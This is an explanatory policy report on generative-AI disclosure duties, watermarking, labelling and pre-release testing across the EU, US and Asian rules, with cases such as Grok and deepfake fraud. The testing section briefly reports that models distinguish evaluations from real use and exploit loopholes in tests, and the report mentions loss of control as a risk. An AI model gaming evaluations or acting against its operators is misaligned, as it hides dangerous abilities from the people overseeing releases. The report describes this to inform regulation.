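# Transparency, watermarking and pre-release testing of generative AI: what is required, how it is done and whether it works

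## The risks, the three kinds of measure and who carries them out

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and image generators and voice-cloning tools are others. Each relies on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer adjusts by training the model on existing text, pictures or recordings. Since about 2023, governments and international bodies have asked developers to do three main things: disclose information about their models, mark what the models produce so that others can recognise it, and test models for dangerous abilities before release.

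### From developer to viewer

Several organisations are usually involved in making and publishing an AI-generated picture. For example, a company might train an image model and sell access to it. A small software firm builds a photo-editing app that sends customers' requests to the model, and a travel magazine uses the app to make a picture of a beach, which it posts on a social network. The model company and the app firm are both providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI model or system and put it on the market. The magazine is a deployer, because it uses the system professionally. The social network is the platform.

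The developer, the magazine and the network can each contribute something the others cannot. The developer can test the model before releasing it, and can build a mark into the picture as the model makes it. The magazine knows whether it is presenting the beach as real. The network controls whether hidden data in the uploaded file survives and whether a notice appears next to the picture. The reader can use only the marks, hidden data and notices that remain.

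Lawmakers disagree about who should have to disclose AI use. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, dating from 2022 to the first days of 2025. Of these, 26 require disclosure from the people who use AI tools, most often in political advertising, and 14 require it from model providers. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, divides the duty between providers, who must mark what their systems produce, and deployers, who must label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people, places or events) and some published text on matters of public interest.

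In practice, the roles can be hard to separate. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so the firm that offers it to users may have altered it and may have no connection with the firm that trained it. Fábrega and colleagues found it unclear who would be responsible for an unmarked picture in that case. They found it equally unclear how far an app builder counts as a provider when it relays requests to someone else's model.

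In other cases, a single business fills nearly every role. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into Musk's social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and the results spread on X. The same business was the developer, app builder and platform, while the user who made the request was the publisher.

### The harms

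Many of those requests were to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the result as about 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children. The figure for children is half a percent of all the images generated, or roughly a hundred images in the sample, so it is much less precise than the larger figure. The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate of 1.8 million, counting only images of women. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people.

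Fraud is the other harm with many documented cases. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with stealing about $129 million from companies around the world, including hospital systems, a bank and a pet food maker. According to the indictment, as described in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an employee in the accounts department would get an email about a confidential transaction that appeared to come from the chief executive. A phone or video call followed, in which the defendants used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. Then a fake lawyer told the employee where to wire the money. No court has yet tried the charges, and extradition requests for all three defendants were still pending when the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026)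 appeared. Much of the alleged scheme relied on older methods, such as a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" that one defendant used.

The evidence for the remaining harms is of a different kind. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, cites security analyses by AI companies as evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. It also reports that, based on test results, several companies could not rule out that their new models would give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. The report classes loss of control as a malfunction. This is the risk that a model acts against the instructions of the people running it, with no criminal involved.

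How well the three measures work depends on the harm. A mark helps against deception, but it does very little for a woman whom Grok has undressed in a photograph, because the picture humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake. It does nothing about a model that explains how to grow a pathogen. Testing can address the pathogen risk, and could have addressed the undressing too.

### How each measure is meant to work

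Disclosure prevents harm only if readers act on it. A customer may pick another product, a journalist may write a critical story, or a regulator may order a change. For that to happen, the document has to describe the danger, and someone with the power to act has to read it and use that power.

X's risk reports are a case where the process failed at the first step, identifying the risk. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks from their services. X had produced three annual reports, and none of them mentioned Grok as a potential risk, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". These reports come from a platform rather than a model maker, and Vergnolle was writing an opinion piece ahead of her full study. The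 European Commission is investigating, and had not reached a decision when she wrote in early December 2026.

Marking depends on a longer chain of steps. Someone has to apply the mark, it has to survive editing and uploading, a detector has to find it, and someone has to show the result to the viewer. If each step works for 80% of the pictures that reach it (an invented figure), the viewer gets a notice for 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of all the pictures.

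Real cases can fail at any of these points:

- Application: a fraudster can pick a tool that adds no mark.
- Survival: some marks sit in data attached to the file, and *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's description of its image watermark, treats the ease of removing such data as a reason to put the signal into the picture itself. That is sturdier, though ordinary image compression can destroy some watermarks as well.
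- Detection: lawmakers often forget this step. Fábrega and colleagues counted 14 bills that require some imperceptible form of disclosure, and only two of them acknowledge that anyone has to detect it. Read literally, the other 12 would accept a watermark that nobody can find.
- Display: an employee on the phone with a cloned voice sees no notice unless the phone or the calling app checks for marks and raises an alarm.

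Even a notice that reaches the viewer can mislead. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) criticises two inferences. People treat a signal that a model produced some of the content as proof of authorship, though a person may have done much of the work. They also take "AI-generated" to mean unreliable or false. The same label would appear on the fake chief executive, which was a deception, and on the magazine's beach, which may be a harmless illustration.

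Pre-release testing measures a model's dangerous abilities, and the strength of its safeguards, before users get it. It works only if the test finds the danger and the result can change the release. The biological tests of 2025 show that results can change a release, because the companies released those models with additional safeguards. It is much harder to observe whether the safeguards have stopped anybody. Twelve companies also published or updated safety frameworks that year for frontier models, which are about as capable as the most advanced models of their time. The frameworks specify which safeguards a model needs given its test results, and when it should not be released at all.

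Dangerous abilities have become harder to find. Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

Grok's problem seems to have been simpler. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when it had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She concludes that its makers removed the safeguards or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, better test methods would have changed little, because anyone could have found the fault by typing the request. The company lacked a person with the authority and the wish to hold the feature back.

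### Laws, codes, standards and commitments

A company may face the same demand in a law, a voluntary code, a technical standard or a political commitment, and the consequences of ignoring it depend on which form it takes.

Breaking a law can lead to a fine. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an inquiry into X over Grok, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue. California's law on AI disclosures sets a penalty of $5,000 for each violation. A few of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues read specify no consequence. Penalties also deter only if an authority enforces the law. An EU ban on AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’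 but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular such websites were still accessible in the EU, though one day is too short a time to judge the ban. The Commission has also demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta on how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

A voluntary code applies only to those who sign it, and sometimes does not strictly bind even them. The EU marking code, published in June 2026, is an optional set of practical steps for meeting the AI Act's legal duties on marking and labelling. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can cite the code's measures as evidence that they comply, while everybody else has to show case by case, to the market surveillance authorities of different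 countries, that their own methods are adequate. Since the code adds no obligations to those in the Act, a signatory that drops a measure loses this easier way of showing compliance and may face questions, but it faces a penalty only if it has also failed the underlying legal duty. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, a law firm's summary, explains that "will" in the code signals a mandatory measure, "encouraged" a recommended one and "may" an optional one. The code has separate sections for providers and deployers but none for platforms as such, although a platform can undo what both have done.

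A technical standard describes how to build something so that other people's products can work with it. The main standard for recording where a file came from comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony. A company that departs from the standard isn't fined, but other companies' software can't verify its records. A standard can gain legal weight when a law relies on it, and the AI Act does this loosely. It requires marking to be as effective and robust as is technically feasible, taking into account the state of the art, which technical standards may reflect.

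Courts cannot enforce political commitments, such as those that governments and companies have made at the AI summits since the one at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. A government or company that breaks one faces only criticism. This matters because most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues surveyed them in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions were starting to make some of the practices legal requirements.

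### What "watermarking" means

Policy texts use "watermarking" to mean several things. Fábrega and colleagues found it used for hidden signals alone, for hidden and visible marks together, for hidden signals together with data attached to a file, and for every method of tracing where content came from. Five of the bills they read use the word without defining it. A Pennsylvania bill defines it as a mark placed on an image or video and requires the mark to cover 30% of the content at no less than 50% opacity, which only a visible stamp could do. A Vermont bill uses the word for embedded information that is reasonably difficult to remove. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, writing about elections, described watermarking as a way to "mark your content as verifiably originating from you". This is nearly the reverse of marking fakes, since the mark goes on genuine content.

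The confusion arises partly because legislators sensibly avoid naming a particular technology, which may soon be out of date. Instead, they describe the result they want and use a familiar word for it. The AI Act avoids the problem by requiring marks in a machine-readable format and treating watermarks as one example. But if a bill just requires a "watermark", a company cannot tell whether a logo in the corner would comply. Even specialists can use the word inconsistently. Fábrega and colleagues restrict it to patterns embedded in the content, but later head a paragraph "Metadata watermarks".

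This report uses narrower definitions. Marking means putting a machine-readable signal into or onto generated content, either as signed metadata or as a watermark. Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file and protected by a cryptographic signature that reveals later tampering. A watermark is part of the content itself, is usually imperceptible and takes a detector to find. A label is a notice that people can see or hear. The magazine's beach picture could have all three, with a signed record in the file, a faint pattern in the pixels and a line of text underneath. A screenshot of the picture alone would lose the record and the text but may well keep the pattern.

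## Working out which rules apply, to whom and from when

A company that makes or uses generative AI can find most of its duties by answering five questions in order. Is it a provider or a deployer? What kind of content does the system produce? In which countries will people use the system or see its output? How much computing went into training the model, and how large is the company? When did the system reach the market? The order matters because a company that wrongly classifies itself as a deployer will then look up the wrong dates and exemptions.

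The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of content and company than most other laws. Its Article 50 requires marking by providers and labelling by deployers. It also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and deployers to tell people when a system is analysing their emotions or biometric traits.

### Provider or deployer

A company counts as a provider under the Act if it offers an AI system in the EU under its own name, even if somebody else developed the system for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, apply this definition to companies that build on others' work. A photo-editing firm that uses another company's image model may rely on marks that the model's developer has built in, but the firm remains responsible if they are inadequate.

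Article 50 applies to systems, not to models as such, so a developer that only publishes the parameters of an open-weight model has no marking duty under it. The Commission still encourages such developers to build marks in. Whoever turns the model into a working product takes on the duty, even if the product is free and open-source.

The deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system, so if a journalist makes a deepfake at work, the deployer is the newspaper. A company that orders an advertisement is not a deployer if the agency alone decides whether and how to use AI. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no labelling duty, even when they post deepfakes on social media, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. Most of the X users who asked Grok to alter photographs would presumably fall under the personal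 exemption, though what they did may still be punishable under other laws.

Platforms that only distribute other people's content are neither providers nor deployers. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap in the rules, but only for very large platforms.

A company's location makes little difference to whether the Act applies. The Act covers a foreign provider that sells in the EU or whose output people use there, unless that use was incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. A foreign advertiser that shows a celebrity deepfake to EU viewers is a deployer under the Act.

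### Which content the EU rules cover

The marking duty covers audio, images, video and text, including partly machine-made work. It excludes source code, very short outputs such as single words and image captions, and messages that only other machines will read. Companies can also leave some technical documents, such as engineering designs, unmarked if only a limited group of professionals will see them and safeguards keep them inside the organisation.

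Most products will encounter the exemption for "standard editing" and other changes that do not substantially alter the user's material. In the European Commission's examples, correcting grammar and translating a text are exempt, but summarising it is not. Removing red-eye from a photograph is also exempt, but removing a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning requires a mark. Because the exemption depends on the change, an app that offers both exempt and non-exempt edits must either distinguish between them or mark everything.

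Deployers' labelling duty is narrower and has its own exceptions. Deepfakes in evidently artistic or satirical work need only lighter disclosure, and text on matters of public interest needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its Guidelines, the European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. On that reading, a travel magazine's realistic picture of an invented beach could need a label, while a picture of an elephant driving a car would not. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the word. The Guidelines are not binding, and a publisher could ask a court to reject them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

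### EU dates, fines and supervisors

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The extension did not cover the notices chatbots must give or deployers' labels, and systems launched on or after 2 August had to mark their output from the first day.

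Nobody has to mark images or recordings made before 2 August, but for text, the date of publication counts. If a company generated an article on a public issue in July and published it in September, the article needs a label unless it qualifies for the exemption for edited text.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower. A small firm with a turnover of €40 million therefore faces a fine of at most €1.2 million, rather than €15 million, which would be more than a third of its turnover.

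The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for supervising a system if the same business developed both the system and its model, with some exceptions, or if the system forms part of a very large platform or search engine. Grok on X meets both conditions. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other systems, including the photo-editing app. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the Office can also inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company cooperates.

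National enforcement started from a weak position. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A small app firm may therefore face very different scrutiny depending on the country.

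### What signing the EU marking code changes

On 8 July 2026 the Commission found that the EU marking code, whose measures include signed metadata and watermarks, adequately covers the Act's duties on marking and labelling. The AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. A company that follows the code does not automatically comply with the Act. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, contrast the code with the EU's harmonised technical standards, which carry a "presumption of conformity" that the code lacks. Under that presumption, authorities must assume that a product meeting such a standard satisfies the corresponding legal requirement unless they can show otherwise.

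The EU institutions describe this status differently. The European Commission advertises a "legally certain pathway" to compliance, whereas the European Parliament and Council wrote in the amending law that codes of this kind "have limited legal effect". The second description is safer for a company's lawyers to rely on. The main advantage of signing is how supervisors treat signatories. They will focus on whether a signatory has carried out the code's measures, and may reduce a fine if it has. A company that has not signed should expect more requests for information, and the Commission wants it to identify the gaps between its own measures and the code's. Signatories that opt out of a section lose these advantages for that section.

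By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with 56 signing both. The providers that signed include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission's list does not include Grok's maker xAI or the image-generation company Midjourney. Some signatories sell marking tools and have no marking duty themselves, so the total is a poor measure of how much generated content the code covers. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

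### Do the four criteria set a standard?

The Act requires marking and detection to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible. Critics can fairly object that nobody can measure compliance with these terms, because the Act contains no error rate, list of edits or test procedure. For example, if a detector recognised 95% of a company's images when they were untouched and 60% after someone had cropped and compressed them (invented figures), the company could not tell from the Act whether its mark was robust enough. Delbianco and colleagues likewise find no "single statutory threshold". They add that an average accuracy score would not settle the question, since it is a poor guide to how well detection works on a short text or an unfamiliar subject.

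The European Commission defines each term. A reliable solution identifies the provider's content accurately under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. An effective solution lets the provider detect its marks and lets people recognise the content. An interoperable one works across different companies' systems. Authorities should judge the combination of techniques as a whole, so that a watermark can make up for the weakness of metadata.

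The Commission also limits the feasibility exception. A provider need not use a technique that is still experimental or unavailable on the market. But it cannot avoid using an established one by claiming that it lacks the money or skill, because feasibility does not depend on the individual company's resources. The cost of a technique does count, mainly where marking would bring little benefit.

These definitions help in the clear cases. A company that marks its images but gives nobody a way to detect the marks has broken the law, however good the marks are. The definitions don't settle whether a detector that finds 60% of edited images is good enough, because "accurately" has no number attached to it either. A figure suited to video would be wrong for short texts, and any figure would soon be out of date, so there are reasons not to set one. The Commission leaves the detail to the code and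 to future technical standards, which means that even companies that refused to sign the voluntary code are judged against it. Delbianco and colleagues suggest that each provider should instead publish a certificate with the error rates of its detector for stated languages, text lengths and kinds of editing. Regulators could then at least compare companies' claims.

### EU rules for the models themselves

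The AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. They must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source releases. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

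The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). For a common type of language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model is still safe enough not to be classified as a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally risky.

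A firm that adapts somebody else's model usually does not take on these duties. In guidance from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a firm becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, a 2026 alert from the law firm WSGR). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI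 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). However, the Commission calls informal technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice".

The EU model code plays the same role here as the marking code does for content. It is voluntary, the Commission has found it adequate, and it gives no presumption of conformity. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the code restricts innovation, although it later signed the marking code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

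### The rules in the United States and Asia

Other jurisdictions mostly regulate the two subjects separately. California's AI Transparency Act and the rules of China and India cover generated content, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the most powerful models. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both.

| Rules | Who and what they cover | Size threshold | Start | Maximum penalty |
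|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers; text, images, audio, video | None | 2 August 2026; marking by older systems, 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 853 | Makers of generative systems; images, audio, video | More than 1 million monthly users | 2 August 2026; large platforms, 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation per day |
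| California SB 53 | Frontier model developers | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier model developers | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027 | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms, app stores and users; text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | None | 1 September 2025 | Set by other laws |
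| India's IT rules, 2026 amendment | Online intermediaries; realistic synthetic images, audio and video | Extra duties for social media with more than 5 million users | 20 February 2026 | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses; notices, labels and safety | Safety duties from 10²⁶ operations | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

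California's content law covers images, audio and video, but not text. It requires hidden disclosures in that content, a free public detector and an option for users to add a visible label. The daily penalty adds up slowly, to about $1.8 million for a single violation that lasts a year. AB 853 has since extended the law to large platforms and device makers. From 2027, large platforms must not knowingly strip certain provenance data and must show users what it contains. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer to record where a picture came from. Article 50 has no counterpart to either rule.

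California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to narrow it, and amendments brought it close to SB 53. The amendments also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

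The federal government has tried to override such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' federal broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so a company that stopped complying because of the order alone would be taking a considerable risk.

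China gives labelling duties to more kinds of parties than any other jurisdiction. AI services must add visible labels in specified cases and put hidden data in the file. Platforms must check for that data and label content they suspect is synthetic, app stores must ask developers about labelling, and users must declare the synthetic content they post. A service may give a user an unlabelled file on request, but only if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

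India's rules apply through the law on online intermediaries, which normally protects a platform from liability for what its users post. A platform that ignores the labelling rules can lose that protection, which could cost it far more than South Korea's small fine. India's definition of synthetic content excludes standalone text and routine good-faith editing. The largest social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer.

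### An example: one assistant, three markets

Suppose that in March 2026 a Canadian company launched an assistant that writes text and makes pictures. The company has three million monthly users and annual revenue of $200 million, and it trained its own model with the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations calculated above. It wants to operate in the EU, California and China.

In the EU the company is the provider of both the model and the system, so the AI Office supervises it. Since 2 August it has had to inform users that they are dealing with AI. Because the assistant was on the market before that date, the company had until 2 December to mark the assistant's text and pictures and provide a detector. The model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the duties for systemic risk applied from launch. If the company publishes a deepfake in its own advertising, it becomes a deployer as well and must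 label the advertisement.

California's AI Transparency Act covers the company because of its number of users. The Act has required hidden disclosures in the company's pictures since 2 August, but it requires nothing for text. The state's SB 53 does not apply, because the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the next model takes three times as much computing to train, it will exceed that threshold, and the company will have to publish a report at release. The company still won't have to publish a safety framework, because its revenue is only $200 million.

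China's rules apply however many users the service has, and they cover the text as well as the pictures. The company needs visible labels where the measures require them and hidden data in the format set by a Chinese national standard. It would also need separate approval before offering the service to the Chinese public.

The company could probably use one set of marks for the EU and California, provided its pictures carry the details that California specifies. It would need separate labels and metadata for China. If the company had licensed the model instead of training it, the systemic-risk duties would apply to the model's developer, and a national authority would normally supervise the assistant. The company would still have to make sure its text and pictures carried marks in the EU.

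## Documenting a model for the public, customers and regulators

The Canadian company in the example above would have to write several documents about its model. The AI Act requires one for regulators, one for firms that build on the model, and a public summary of the training data. California's AB 2013, which has no size threshold, requires a separate public summary. A larger model would also need a release report under SB 53. The document for regulators is the most detailed, and the public normally won't see it.

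### What regulators and customers receive

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The file covers how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. *Annex XI* to the Act sets the minimum contents, which vary with the model's size and risk. They include the amount of computing used, the training time and the energy consumption, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Authorities must keep the file confidential. Because they receive it only on request, an outdated file can go unnoticed until an authority asks for it.

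The second document goes to firms that build the model into their own products, such as the photo-editing firm. It must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for those firms to meet their own legal duties, though the provider may protect trade secrets. The minimum contents, listed in *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the release date and how the model works with outside hardware and software. The list does not cover how well a built-in watermark survives resizing or compression, so the photo-editing firm should ask about that separately.

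Companies that have signed the EU model code can use the code's standard form for both documents. The form shows whether each item goes to the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and architecture, need not produce either document unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the summary of training content, which matters because a model's parameters reveal very little about its training data. An analysis in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

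### The public summary of training content

Providers must write the public summary of training content using a form that the European Commission published in July 2025. They must post the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model by the day the model reaches the EU market. One purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

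The required detail depends on where the data came from, because the Commission weighed trade secrets against other people's rights for each source. Providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind (text, for instance) used in training. For web pages that their own software collected, they list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content came from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

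A provider has to disclose much less about licensed data. It only has to say whether it has commercial licences and for which kinds of data, since the rightsholders already know about their own contracts. It has to name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. For the total amount of data, it picks one of three very wide ranges. The think tank Open Future had proposed exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* calls the result watered down.

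California's AB 2013 covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) goes through the 12 topics developers must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it collected and first used them. Developers must also state whether the data contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights. The law does not require a list of domains. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to use its general law against unfair competition to enforce it.

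An illustrator could not learn from either summary whether a company had used a particular drawing. The EU's list of domains would help her most, because she could check it for the site that hosts her portfolio. If the site is not on the list, she can ask the company, but the Commission only recommends that companies answer.

### One summary checked against the form

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and follows the form's headings. The table compares its main entries with what the Commission asks for.

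| Entry | What the form requires | What OpenAI wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Publication by the day the model reaches the EU market | Summary dated 2 September 2026, model on the market 3 September | On time, going by the dates |
| Versions covered | Each version by name | GPT-6 Astra and all later releases in its lifecycle | Too broad |
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each kind | The top range for text, images, audio and video | Complete |
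| Large public datasets | Name and link, or a description with dates | Text from Common Crawl | No link, version or dates |
| Commercial licences | Yes or no | "Other", with a note about broad partnerships | Not answered |
| Other private datasets | Kinds of data, nature of the content, languages | All four kinds, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | Content and languages missing |
| Web crawler | Name, behaviour, period of collection | GPTBot, designed to obey site owners' instructions, about March 2013 to May 2026 | Complete, with an odd start date |
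| Crawled domains | Names of the top 10% | Types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources | Missing |
| User data | Whether used, and from which products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Mostly complete |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that generated it, and information about any others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and outside models | Partly answered |
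| Illegal content | Measures taken | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | Unclear which ones OpenAI used |

The missing domain names matter most to rightsholders. In the form, the European Commission asks for names such as "example.com" and suggests a downloadable file, and its *General FAQ* also describes a list of the top 10% of domains. A description of the types of site is therefore hard to defend as a list of names. OpenAI could point to the Commission's explanatory notice, which mentions a summary of the domains in "narrative form". That wording caused confusion when it appeared, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

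The entry on public datasets has two gaps. Common Crawl is an archive of web pages published in dated editions, and OpenAI doesn't say which editions it used, so readers can't look up which pages were in them. OpenAI also ticked images, audio and video as covered by public datasets but named no large dataset for any of them. The 3% rule allows this only if OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets for each, since 33 datasets of 3% each would add up to 99%. OpenAI may have used that many, but if it didn't, it left out names it had to give.

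The start date is puzzling too, because OpenAI did not exist until December 2015. According to Popular AI, the company stated in its California disclosure that it began collecting data around 2018. The earlier date may refer to older material that someone else collected for it, but the summary contains no explanation.

Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab grades these documents separately for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In the lab's running list of summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*, GPT-6 Astra's summary gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google, Anthropic and Meta have similar grades. Pleias, a small French developer, has A+ for both, and the Swiss AI Initiative has A and A+ for its model Apertus. Developers can therefore fill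 in the form properly, though the comparison somewhat favours the Swiss team, a public consortium that has no secrets to protect because it releases its training data anyway.

### System cards and release reports

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's test results and safeguards, usually published at release. SB 53 lets companies use a system card as the report it requires. Every developer covered by the law must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Those above the law's revenue threshold must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

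System cards tend to contain little about training data. The passage in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) names three broad sources: the public internet, partner companies, and users and human trainers. It describes filtering in general terms, so a copyright holder would learn almost nothing from the passage.

The sections on testing are much longer, but outsiders often can't check the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies commonly leave out the details needed to repeat an evaluation. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that figure, a customer can't tell whether a high score reflects the model's ability or the presence of the answers in its training data.

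Cards also change after release. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026 to add information about safeguards for customers who use the model through its programming interface. A company that bases a purchase on a card should keep a dated copy and check later versions for changes.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The study by Wan and colleagues is the third and latest edition of an index that began in 2023. The researchers, from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, score companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing, 30 the model and its tests, and 36 its distribution and use. One indicator is whether a company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data.

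The team contacted 23 companies and asked them to report on their own practices. It scored 13, collecting the information itself for six, and let companies clarify their practices. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

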